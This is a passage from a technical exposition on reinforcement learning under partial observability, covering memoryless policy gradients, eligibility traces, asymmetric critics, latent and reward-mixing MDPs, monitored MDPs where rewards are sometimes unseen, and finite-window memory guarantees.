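plus an error proportional to ε², where P(o) is the share of steps with observation o. The shift in the occupancy weights appears only in the error term, so a sufficiently small step always improves the policy unless every bracket is zero.

If the policy for the machine starts at q = 0.1, moving it by ε = 0.05 towards always running the machine fast raises q to 0.145. The formula predicts a gain of 0.036 per step, but the true gain is 0.024. Any ε above roughly 0.15 makes the policy worse.

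Their estimates discount later rewards. The discount factor has to approach 1 to remove the bias, but not too quickly. One schedule that works sets it to 1 − K^(−1/4) after K visits to an observation, which gives 0.9 after 10,000 visits and 0.99 after 100 million. Jaakkola and colleagues note that much faster schedules exist.

The method stops at a local maximum, which may not be the best policy. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row in situations it cannot tell apart. It earns 2 for choosing A both times, 1 for choosing B both times and 0 otherwise. If it picks A with probability p, the expected return is 2p² + (1 − p)², whose slope is 6p − 2. If p starts below 1/3, following the gradient leads the agent to always choose B.

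Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no refinement is likely to remove this limit in general. Gradient methods run quickly because they don't guarantee finding the best policy. Even the best policy of this kind can be very poor. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent looking for a printer needs an infinite number of steps on average under any deterministic memoryless policy.

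### Early experiments

Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a variant of this method that updates the policy after every step:

| Problem | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Learned random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two states that look alike | −1 per step | about 0 per step |
| Rock-paper-scissors with five options | −1 per round | about 0 per round |
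| Grid with 11 squares | 0.024 per step | 0.047 per step |
| Sending jobs to three servers | 87% of jobs placed | 95% of jobs placed |

In the first problem, taken from Singh and colleagues, the best memoryless policy chooses actions A and B with equal probability. In the second, the opponent exploits any option the agent plays too often, and the learned probabilities came within 0.01 of the optimum. On the grid, a method with memory had already reached 0.12, so randomness made up for only part of the loss. The results come from single runs, which Williams and Singh describe as representative.

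Lookahead alone can also work well if a good deterministic policy exists. Loch and Singh ran Sarsa with λ = 0.9 on four standard problems in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (1998). Their version gives each combination of observation and action a *trace*, which is set to 1 when the agent uses that combination and is multiplied by γλ at each later step. The algorithm uses each new error to correct all its value estimates in proportion to their traces.

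In a maze where the agent detected only the eight neighbouring squares, the learned policy took 416 steps in total from the 46 possible starting squares. This matched the best memoryless policy, which Littman had found with a computationally demanding exhaustive method. An agent that always knew its position would need 404 steps. On two smaller problems, Loch and Singh evaluated every deterministic memoryless policy (4,096 for one problem and 243 for the other) and confirmed that Sarsa had found the best one. In an office world with 89 states, the learned policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 44.6% and 58.6% for two earlier methods that estimated the hidden state.

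Loch and Singh attribute this to the conflicting evidence that an aliased observation produces. An action may lead to a promising place from one hidden state and to a bad one from another, and a one-step target mixes the two. A few steps later, the agent may receive an observation that distinguishes the two cases. They conjecture that each problem has a minimum λ, just large enough to span the steps before such an observation. Values between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best in their tests, which slightly surprised them because earlier advice for hidden states was to use λ = 1.

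### When learning costs more than missing information

In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) calculates exactly how much a low λ can worsen performance in a control engineering problem where a good memoryless policy exists. The agent observes a number v and tries to keep it near 0 with a control u. A hidden number z also affects v, so that v changes at the rate z + u. Random shocks drive z, and their effect fades with a time constant of 1, which is 20 steps for an agent that acts every 0.05 time units. The penalty is v² + u² per unit of time. Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic penalties are called *linear-quadratic*, and the best possible controller for them is known from theory.

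That controller estimates z from the whole history of v and has a cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless policy, u = −1.649v, has a cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4% higher. Gözel calls this difference the *policy-class gap*, because no learning algorithm restricted to memoryless policies can avoid it.

The *learning gap* adds to the loss from lack of memory and is much larger. With λ = 0, the expected update of a standard actor-critic learner is zero only at u = −24.79v. This policy reacts to v fifteen times as strongly as the best one, and its cost is 0.2964, which is 35% higher.

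The critic causes the displacement, even though it can represent the true future cost exactly. Its estimate and the true cost are both a constant plus multiples of v and v². At the best memoryless policy, the correct coefficient of v² (the curvature) is 1.11, but the critic learns 16.7.

When v is large, z has usually been pushing it in that direction and still is. In the long run, z adds back on average almost exactly as much movement as the control removes, so v barely shrinks from one step to the next. A critic that treats v as the state therefore predicts that a large v will stay large for a very long time and assigns it an enormous cost, even though the push from z soon fades. The actor responds to this exaggerated cost by controlling v more and more strongly, until the cost of the control balances it. A critic that also receives z does not have this bias, and the actor then settles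 at the best memoryless policy.

Gözel checked the calculation by starting six simulated learners at the best policy, which has a control strength of 1.649. All six moved away from it, and after 1.2 million steps their control strength had risen to about 4.8.

The damage is roughly bounded, because very strong control cancels the hidden push almost perfectly. v then stays near 0, and nearly all the cost is control effort, which approaches 0.300 here. This holds for any hidden push with the same average power, whatever its distribution. The resting point is less predictable. Across five kinds of disturbance with the same variance and correlations over time, it ranged from 8.75 to 29.88, while the cost stayed within 7% of 0.300.

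#### A narrow range of λ

Raising λ removes the learning gap only when λ is close to 1. The excess over the best memoryless policy is still 33% at λ = 0.9 and hardly changes at 0.95, which many practitioners consider a safe value. It falls from about a third to about 1% between 0.98 and 0.99.

With the problem's discount factor, the learner looks ahead about 10 steps at λ = 0.9, 45 at 0.98 and 80 at 0.99. Across nine combinations of time constant and step length, the excess halved when the lookahead was 1.9 to 3.4 times the hidden variable's time constant. The same λ can therefore be adequate for one environment and far too low for another. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% in the standard problem but 3.9% if z fades twice as fast.

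Gözel also trained neural networks on the problem with PPO for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. Some networks received only the current v, while others received the last 32 values, which contain enough information to estimate z. The table gives median costs.

| λ | Cost predicted for a memoryless learner | PPO, current value only | PPO, last 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
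| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Stacking 32 observations made almost no difference at λ = 0.9, and no run, with or without stacking, beat the best memoryless policy. The stacked observations contained the information needed to do better, but the networks apparently did not learn to use it.

With constant exploration noise, PPO still left the good policy in all five runs at λ = 0.9, which counts against the explanation that it stops exploring too early. Gözel had predicted in writing that constant noise would protect the policy. With the same noise and λ = 0.99, four of five runs stayed. Varying the noise over two orders of magnitude showed no threshold above which learning was safe.

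The exact results concern the average update, and Gözel does not prove that a learner converges to the resting point. The PPO runs at λ = 0.9 ended with higher costs than predicted. In three of the five runs with constant noise, the control strength rose, became unstable and then dropped to almost nothing, which the theory does not explain. The formula for the resting point also assumes a normally distributed disturbance.

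The finding about stacked observations is the least certain. It comes from one family of environments, one algorithm and one implementation. An earlier implementation by Gözel did reach the best memoryless policy with stacked observations at λ = 0.9, in a shorter training run. Gözel did not identify which difference between the two programs caused the different results, and did not test recurrent networks.

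### Disagreement as a detector

In an MDP, every λ leads to the same Q-values. With hidden states, λ = 0 gives the Q-values of the averaged MDP, whereas λ = 1 averages the actual returns. Comparing the Q-values learned with two different settings of λ can therefore reveal hidden states. Allen and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of Q-values the *λ-discrepancy*.

On a machine that has been running for a long time, the two estimates differ by −6γq(1 − q) for a fast run and by +6γq² for a slow one. With q = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, these are −1.35 and +1.35. The differences cancel when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so the value of the observation is the same for every λ. Comparing Q-values detects the hidden temperature, which a comparison of observation values alone would miss.

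The test requires no knowledge of the hidden states and works with almost any policy. Allen and colleagues prove that if one memoryless policy produces a discrepancy, then all do except a set of probability zero. A discrepancy of zero sometimes, but not always, means that the look-alike states always occur in fixed proportions, which makes the problem equivalent to an MDP and the hidden fact harmless noise.

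In other cases the hidden state matters but its effects cancel. In the *Parity Check* problem, the agent sees two colours in sequence, then chooses up or down. Up is right if the colours belong to the same family, and down is right otherwise. Neither colour alone indicates the right action, so every observation has an expected return of 0 under every memoryless policy, for any λ. The remedy is to give the agent one bit of memory with randomly chosen update rules. The added memory changes nothing in an MDP, but in Parity Check almost any such rule breaks the symmetry and produces a discrepancy.

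Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy as a training signal. They gave a recurrent PPO agent two critics with different λ and penalised it for differences between their estimates, which encourages it to remember whatever makes the estimates agree. On four large problems, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, this agent learned faster and ended with higher returns than ordinary recurrent PPO, averaged over 30 runs. In the larger of two versions of a search for valuable rocks, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The theory covers only values that have converged, so a discrepancy early in training may only reflect inaccurate critics. The critics also estimate the values of situations, not actions, and on the machine, comparing those estimates reveals no discrepancy until the agent's memory retains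 something about its past actions.

### Critics that receive hidden information

A long lookahead is unnecessary if the critic receives the hidden state. This is often possible when training in a simulator, and the finished agent still works without the hidden state because only the critic uses it. For a memoryless agent on the machine, a critic that receives the temperature learns that a hot machine's value is 6q lower than a cool one's. It then estimates the correct gap, 2 − 6q − 6γq, even at λ = 0.

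If the actor has a memory, however, the critic needs more than the state. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, illustrate this with a maze in which a fork leads to heaven on one side and hell on the other. A priest elsewhere in the maze can tell the agent which side is which. An agent that reaches the fork after visiting the priest can expect a much higher return than one that hasn't visited him, but the state is the same in both cases. A critic that receives only the state has to assign both situations the same value, so the agent can't learn from it that the visit was worthwhile. Baisero and Amato also prove that a value based only on the state is in general not well defined, because the state does not determine what an agent with memory will do next.

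Their solution is a critic that receives both the state and the agent's history h. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, its values are exactly the ones that the policy gradient requires:

V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h]

Baisero and Amato compared critics that received the agent's history, the state, or both on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. The critic that received only the state was competitive on just one task. The critic that received both matched or beat the others on all eight, and only agents trained with it solved the two mazes with the priest.

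If the critic has the full history, its values are already correct in principle, and Baisero and Amato suggest that adding the state merely saves it from having to learn a good summary of a long history. A real agent's memory usually loses information, and then the state also corrects an error. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares upper bounds on the error after a limited amount of training, for critics that are linear in their adjustable weights. Without the state, the bound contains terms for the difference between the true belief and the belief that the agent's memory supports. These terms disappear when the critic has the state, because the state and the agent's memory together are Markovian. This suggests that hidden information is most useful when aliasing is severe, although a smaller upper bound does not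 guarantee a smaller error.

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the gradient stays unbiased if the simulator gives the critic any signal that depends on the state, even one that reveals only part of it. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state. They propose two tests for choosing a signal. One measures statistical dependence before training, and the other measures afterwards how much the signal improved the critic's predictions.

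The problem can still be hard after the bias is removed. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) shows that the basic version of this method, which uses tables for the policy and for a critic that receives both state and history, can need a number of episodes that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof relies on standard assumptions about computational hardness, and it applies even to a class of POMDPs whose observations are guaranteed to be informative about the hidden state.

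## What can past rewards reveal about the hidden fact?

In a simulator, a critic can read the hidden state directly. An agent elsewhere has to infer it, and the rewards it receives can help because they depend on the hidden state too. The usual belief update for a POMDP uses only actions and observations. Adding the latest reward r gives

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′, a) Σₛ Pr(s′, r | s, a) b(s)

The sum now weights each possible move from s to s′ by the probability that it happens and produces the reward r. This evidence is useful only when the hidden fact is not drawn independently at each step.

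Cao and Guo (2007), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes With Reward Information*, call a policy that may depend on past rewards a *reward-information policy*. The best policy of this kind is never worse than the best one that uses only observations and actions, since it can always ignore the rewards. In an MDP, an agent that knows the reward function gains nothing by also seeing the rewards. With hidden states, Cao and Guo have to distinguish four cases:

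| | Agent sees each reward | Agent does not see the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the reward function | Rewards and observations both update the belief | Only observations update the belief, as in most planning work |
| Does not know the reward function | The agent must also estimate the function, as in most reinforcement learning | At best, the agent can compare totals from repeated trials |

In their example, a robot is in a row of three rooms and cannot see which room it is in. The action "left" moves it left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and "right" does the reverse. If it runs into an outer wall, it stays where it is, receives a reward of −1 and hears a beep. If the robot initially considers all three rooms equally likely and chooses "left", the probabilities for the left, middle and right rooms become 0.8, 0 and 0.2 after a beep, or 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after silence.

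The beep changes the belief a great deal but doesn't help this robot avoid walls in the long run, because evidence about the hidden state helps only if it can change the agent's choice of action. With or without a beep, going back the other way is at least as good as the alternative. A robot that alternates between left and right hits a wall on 2/9 of its steps, and a calculation over all the beliefs that can arise shows that listening for beeps cannot lower this. A robot that could see its room would hit a wall on only 1/9 of its steps.

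On the machine that runs hot, by contrast, the agent needs to remember only its last reward. A reward of 0 means its last action was slow, and any other reward means it was fast, so the agent can do as well by remembering the reward as by remembering the action.

### Ten steps in an unknown context

Suppose a hidden context lasts for ten steps and is good with probability 0.6. A risky action earns +1 in the good context and −1 in the bad one, while a safe action always earns 0. The agent knows these numbers but not which context it is in.

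An agent that ignores past rewards should always take the risky action, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step on average and 2.0 in total. An agent that uses rewards as evidence takes the risky action once. If it earns 1, the context must be good, so it keeps taking the risky action and finishes with 10. If it loses 1, it switches to the safe action and finishes with −1. Its average total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, close to the 6.0 it would earn if it knew the context in advance.

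Trying the risky action can be right even when it loses on average. Suppose its reward is 1 in a good context and −1 in a bad one, and the context is good with probability 0.3. The action's mean reward is then −0.4, so an agent that ignores past rewards does best to choose the safe action every time and earn 0. But with ten steps to go, an agent that tries the risky action once and then adapts earns 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 on average. Over those ten steps, one try is worthwhile whenever the probability of a good context is above 1/11.

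Real rewards are rarely this clear. Suppose the good context is again likely with probability 0.6, but the risky action now earns +1 80% of the time in the good context and 20% of the time in the bad one, and −1 otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, each win multiplies the odds of a good context by 4 and each loss divides them by 4, so one loss at the start lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.27. The best policy still takes the risky action after that loss, and switches to the safe action once losses outnumber wins by two, or by one if only three steps remain.

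| | Certain rewards | Rewards that fit the context 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past rewards | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Uses past rewards as well as possible | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Knows the context in advance | 6.0 | 3.6 |

### Learning what the contexts are

The agent in this example knows what each context is like. A learning agent has to find that out over many episodes, without ever being told which context it was in. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study a general version of the problem. A *latent MDP* consists of M different MDPs with the same states and actions. Chance picks one of them at the start of each episode, and the agent acts in it for H steps. If the agent knows the model, its belief needs only one number per context m:

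b′(m) ∝ b(m) Tₘ(s′ | s, a) Rₘ(r | s, a)

where Tₘ and Rₘ are the transition and reward probabilities in context m. With rewards of 0 or 1, as Kwon and colleagues point out, the best policy that ignores the past earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns. The reason is that the agent can act as if it were in the context that contributes most to the total, and nothing it does in the other contexts can lose points. The guarantee fails in the ten-step example because rewards there can be negative. With a good context at probability 0.3, the two policies earn 0 and 2.3.

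In a *reward-mixing MDP*, the contexts differ only in their rewards. Average rewards are not enough to learn such a problem. For example, two worlds might each have two equally likely contexts and two actions, A and B. In the first world, both actions give a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other. In the second, A gives 1 only in one context and B gives 1 only in the other. Each action's average reward is 1/2 in both worlds. But if A has just given 0, switching to B will give 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

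Correlations between rewards from the same episode distinguish the two worlds. If the agent tries both actions in each episode and multiplies the two rewards, the product averages 1/2 in the first world and 0 in the second. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, build a learning algorithm for two equally likely contexts on this idea. Let x and y be two combinations of state and action, and let D(x) be half the difference between the mean rewards of x in the two contexts. Then

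average of (reward of x × reward of y) − (average reward of x) × (average reward of y) = D(x) D(y)

Suppose actions A, B and C give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one context and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the other. All three averages are 0.5, and the half-differences D are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent cannot measure the half-differences directly, but it can measure their products: 0.12 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C. From these, D(A)² = 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06 = 0.16, so D(A) is 0.4 or −0.4. The sign depends only on which context is called the first.

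In larger problems, some pairs of states never occur in the same episode, so the agent cannot measure their correlation and may be unable to recover the contexts. Kwon and colleagues prove that it can still find a nearly optimal policy because, roughly speaking, no policy can exploit a correlation that cannot appear within an episode. Their algorithm seeks out pairs of states that have rarely occurred together, then looks for a model that fits all the measured correlations to within their margins of error. The number of episodes it needs grows as S²A², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and they show that no algorithm can improve on this growth.

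#### More than two contexts

Comparing rewards in pairs can fail to reveal that they depend on a shared hidden fact. Suppose there are four equally likely contexts and three actions, whose rewards are 1, 1, 1 in the first context; 1, 0, 0 in the second; 0, 1, 0 in the third; and 0, 0, 1 in the fourth. Each action has a reward of 1 half the time, and any two of the rewards are independent. Yet the first two rewards determine the third, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. An agent that measured only averages and pairwise correlations could not distinguish these rewards from three independent coin tosses.

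*Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with M contexts, it is enough for the agent to correlate rewards in groups of 2M − 1, or in groups of H if the episode length H is smaller. With groups of 2M − 1, the number of episodes needed grows like (SA)^(2M−1), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, this factor is 3.2 million for three contexts and 1.28 billion for four.

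A large number is unavoidable in the worst case. Kwon and colleagues construct a problem that works like a combination lock, with one correct action at every step. The rewards look like fair coin tosses unless the agent chooses every correct action in a single episode, in which case they are correlated. The lock can have a number of steps proportional to √M, so an agent may have to try a number of combinations that grows exponentially with √M. But if the rewards in each context have no noise, groups whose size is proportional to log M are enough.

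The 2022 algorithm also needs fewer episodes for high accuracy, because it doesn't try to recover the contexts. With two contexts, recovering them to within an error of ε can require a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁴, while finding a policy within ε of the best takes only a number proportional to 1/ε². However, searching for a model that matches all the correlations may take computing time exponential in SA, and Kwon and colleagues leave that problem open.

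#### Contexts that also change the transitions

If the contexts also differ in their transitions, the mix of contexts among the episodes that reach a given state depends on the agent's policy, as it did for visitors to the online shop's games page. The same correlation can then mean different things under different policies. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm for this general case that needs no assumption about how different the contexts are and does not need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

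The algorithm keeps a list of all the models that fit the data so far. It looks for a memoryless policy for which two of these models make different predictions. It then collects new data by switching between such test policies in the middle of an episode, sometimes with a random action at the switch. It removes models that don't fit the new data and stops when all remaining models make the same predictions for every memoryless policy. Kwon and colleagues prove that these models then also make nearly the same predictions for policies with memory.

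| Problem | Number of episodes that suffices | Number that the hardest cases require |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely contexts, different rewards | S²A²/ε² | S²A²/ε² |
| M contexts, different rewards | (SA)^(2M−1)/ε² | (SA) to a power that grows like √M, divided by ε² |
| M contexts, different rewards and transitions | (a polynomial in S, A, H and M)^(2M−1)/ε² | (SA)^M |

The table leaves out logarithms and some factors that depend on H. The polynomial in the last row is so large that the result is purely theoretical for now. With two contexts, it contributes a factor of S¹⁸A¹²H²¹. For 10 states and 2 actions, this factor is smaller than the number of possible action sequences, 2^H, only if an episode lasts hundreds of steps. Learning takes much less data if the contexts are clearly different or episodes are long, because the agent can then identify the context within an episode and sort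 its data by context.

### Rewards that the agent does not always see

So far, the agent has seen every reward it earned. In practice, it may miss some rewards because a supervisor has gone home or a sensor has failed, even though its actions are as good or bad as before. In 2024, Parisi and colleagues proposed the *monitored MDP* for such cases. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two linked MDPs, one for the environment and one for a monitor. The agent sees the states of both and acts on both. After each step, the monitor shows either the true environment reward or nothing, and using the monitor may reduce the agent's reward. The agent's task is to maximise the total reward it earns, including rewards it never sees.

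In the ten-step example, when rewards are certain, an agent that sees no rewards earns 2.0 on average, and one that sees only the first reward earns 5.6. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3.6 in reward for a monitor that shows it the first reward.

Standard exploration methods work badly when the agent can't always see its reward. They are *optimistic*, meaning they value an untested action at the most it could plausibly earn, so that the agent tries it and corrects the estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a large coin, a small coin and a button that the agent must press before it can see what a coin is worth. Pressing the button only lowers the agent's total reward. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, so it collects the small one, which is closer, without pressing the button. It sees no reward, so it can't correct its estimate and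 does the same next time.

#### Worst-case assumptions

If the monitor never shows some of the rewards, the agent cannot learn them, however much it explores. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that is best if each of these rewards has the lowest possible value. In their illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which may be another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent should move up, even if the treasure chest is there.

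An agent cannot immediately distinguish a reward that the monitor never shows from one that it shows rarely. If the agent assumes the worst too early, it will avoid actions whose rewards it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues solve this with two kinds of episode. In some, the agent maximises reward and assumes the worst about whatever it has never seen. In the others, the exploratory episodes, it tries to see new rewards. After N attempts at an action without seeing its reward, it assumes the chance of seeing it next time is at most 1 − e^(−β/N), where β sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, this is 26% after 10 attempts and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying to see that reward. In their experiments, the number of exploratory episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

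Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several squares that are also worth −10 but whose reward the agent never sees. A button switches the monitor on or off, and each step with the monitor on reduces the reward by 0.2. Over 30 runs, the algorithm learned to go to the treasure, avoid the squares with hidden rewards and leave the monitor off. The best earlier method kept visiting those squares because it never corrected its random initial guess about their rewards. The researchers note that it would also have learned to avoid them if it had started with pessimistic guesses. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other 5.

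They also tried a monitor that, when on, shows rewards only 5% of the time. The agent still found the right policy but took much longer, as the theory predicts. The bound on the number of poor decisions is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability that the monitor shows a reward. Reducing ρ from 100% to 5% therefore makes the bound 20 times larger, and an analysis of a simpler problem indicates that no algorithm could avoid this dependence. Giving the agent a correct model of the monitor in advance reduced the time to find the policy by 30%.

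#### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

Worst-case reasoning treats every unseen reward as completely unknown. People usually assume that similar situations have similar rewards, and a neural network can generalize in a comparable way. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 room. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. One network learns to predict rewards from cases where the robot saw them, and a second learns Q-values from these predictions.

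In the simplest version, the robot could ask to see its reward, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step on which it asked. It soon learned to water properly and stopped asking. Two simpler methods did worse. A robot that counted unseen rewards as 0 kept asking at every step, and a robot that discarded steps without a visible reward kept asking whenever it watered a plant. Both had learned to treat watering as worthwhile only when they could see the reward.

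In a harder version, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, those rewards left open the possibility that watering plants in the right half was harmful. The robot still learned to water plants in both halves, and its reward predictions were almost equally accurate in each, with a squared error on the right 1.004 times that on the left. This worked because plants in both halves do have the same rewards, which the data could not have established.

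Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti to the right half, with a reward of −1 for watering a cactus. The cacti look different from the plants, but the robot watered them at a similar rate. The prediction error on the right was now more than two billion times the error on the left. The ratio is this large mostly because the predictions on the left were nearly perfect, since confusing a reward of −1 with a reward of 1 gives a squared error of only 4.

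Their remedy is to train 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar objects and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly draws ten of them and improves its policy according to the most pessimistic. They tested this in a room where the robot had seen rewards for both plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained new kinds of plant. A robot with the ordinary reward model watered one new kind about four times per episode on average, more often than it watered familiar plants in the monitored half, though runs differed widely and the confidence interval was 0.8 to 8.0. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 29% more. Whether caution was the better choice depends on what the new plants need, and the robot has no data on that.

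#### What is still learnable

Mohammedalamen and Bowling sort monitored MDPs by comparing all the reward functions that would look the same to the agent. A problem is *solvable* if some policy is optimal for every one of them. This can happen when even the highest possible value of an unseen reward would not make the action that earns it worth taking. Otherwise the problem is *unsolvable*, though the agent can still choose the best policy for the worst case or rely on an assumption about which situations are alike. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal for at least one of the possible reward functions, as when the agent never sees any reward.

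### Rewards in training but not in deployment

Many agents observe rewards only during training, because calculating the reward requires a simulator or a human judge. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, point out that an agent can use the rewards it observes to infer the hidden state, which standard solutions for POMDPs do not allow. An agent that relies on rewards in this way can perform very well in training and fail once the rewards stop.

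In the ten-step example with certain rewards, suppose the agent's policy takes its last reward as an input, and the software enters 0 when there is no reward. Two rules earn the maximum of 5.6 in training. One switches to the safe action after any reward that is not positive, and the other switches only after a negative reward. The risky action never earns 0 in training, so the two rules behave identically there. In deployment, the first rule switches to the safe action after one step and earns 0.2 on average. The second never switches and earns 2.0, the same as a policy that ignored rewards from the start.

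The obvious precaution is to use rewards only to adjust the policy in training, not as inputs to it. The agent's memory must then retain the relevant facts without them, and a memory trained only to predict future observations may not do so. In Baisero and Amato's example, an agent carries goods from a loading point to an unloading point. It observes its position but not whether it is loaded. The load does not affect what it will observe next, so a model can predict its observations without tracking the load. The best reward estimate that a model that does not track the load can support is 1/2, while the true reward is 0 or 1 depending on the load.

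## How much memory makes the problem Markovian again?

An agent that uses its complete record of observations, actions and rewards as the state always faces a Markovian problem, because no earlier history remains that could improve its predictions. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, call this problem the history-state MDP. A policy is optimal for it if and only if it is optimal for the original POMDP.

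The problem with keeping the full history is its size. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million different histories of ten steps. Within a single run no history occurs twice, so a learner with one table entry per history would never update any entry twice. The belief state is more compact and loses nothing relevant, but the agent can compute it only if it knows the transition and observation probabilities. Most practical methods therefore keep less than the full history. How much they can leave out depends on how quickly old actions and observations stop being relevant.

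### One remembered action

On the machine that runs hot, the past stops mattering after one step, and remembering the last action turns the problem into an MDP with two states. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values are:

| Last action | Q-value of fast | Q-value of slow |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 10.53 | 9.47 |
| fast | 4.53 | 9.47 |

The best policy alternates between fast and slow and earns 1 per step, compared with 1/6 for the best memoryless policy and 0 for the best deterministic memoryless policy. Q-learning now finds this table however the agent explores, because a fast run after a slow one earns 2 whether the agent runs the machine fast 10% or 90% of the time. The cycles and poor fixed points also disappear, and an ε-greedy learner settles on alternating, apart from its occasional random actions.

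The agent has to remember its actions, or rewards that reveal them. It gets the same observation at every step, so a record of its last hundred observations gives it no information. Stacking the last few screen images, as game-playing programs often do, would be useless here for the same reason.

The number of possible records of recent steps grows quickly with the number of steps recorded. If a fast run heats the machine for the next 20 steps instead of one, the agent needs to know whether any of its last 20 actions was fast. A table indexed by those actions has 2²⁰ rows, about a million. A counter of the steps since the last fast run needs only 21 values, but somebody has to know that this is the right thing to count.

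### How fast old steps stop mattering

The simplest general-purpose memory is a *finite window* of the last few observations and actions, which the agent treats as the state. This requires no knowledge of the environment, but the window is not a true state because older observations and actions may still carry information. The question is how large an error leaving them out causes.

Suppose a slow run cools a hot machine only 90% of the time. One observer is sure that the machine is hot, and another is sure that it is cool. After one slow run, they give probabilities of 0.1 and 0 that it is hot. After two slow runs, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0, and a single fast run at any point brings complete agreement. This fading of the starting belief is called *filter stability* (a filter is a procedure for updating beliefs). If it holds, an agent that has forgotten everything before the window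 has nearly the same beliefs as one that remembers everything.

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, turned this into a guarantee. They measure the overlap between two probability distributions by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and adding these up. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no outcome in common have an overlap of 0. Let D be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action, and E the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. Then disagreement between beliefs shrinks on average by a factor of at least

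α = (1 − D)(2 − E)

per step, provided that α is below 1. Q-learning with a window of N past steps converges, and the policy it learns loses at most

4 c αᴺ / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy that uses the full history, where c is the largest possible reward or cost in absolute terms. The guarantee starts to count after the first N steps, when the window is full.

For the machine that cools 90% of the time, D is 0.9. The observation is always the same, so E is 1 and α is 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the possible returns range from −40 to 20.

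| Actions remembered | Largest error in the probability of "hot" | Bound on the loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 160 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0 |

The true loss is zero because alternating is still the best policy, and one remembered action is enough to alternate. That action also nearly determines the apparent reward. A fast run after a slow one earns between 1.4 and 2 on average under any policy, whereas without memory the average for a fast run can range from −4 to 2. On the original machine, where a slow run always works, α is 0 and the bound correctly gives a loss of zero for a window of one step.

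The bound is often far too pessimistic. Kara and Yüksel tested it on three versions of a machine-repair problem with a faulty sensor. In two of them α was above 1, so the bound gave no useful guarantee, but longer windows still reduced the loss. In the third, D was 0.5 and E was 0.6, which gives α = 0.7. With their costs and discount factor, the bound is 400 × 0.7ᴺ. The total discounted cost can never exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if the window covers at least nine past steps.

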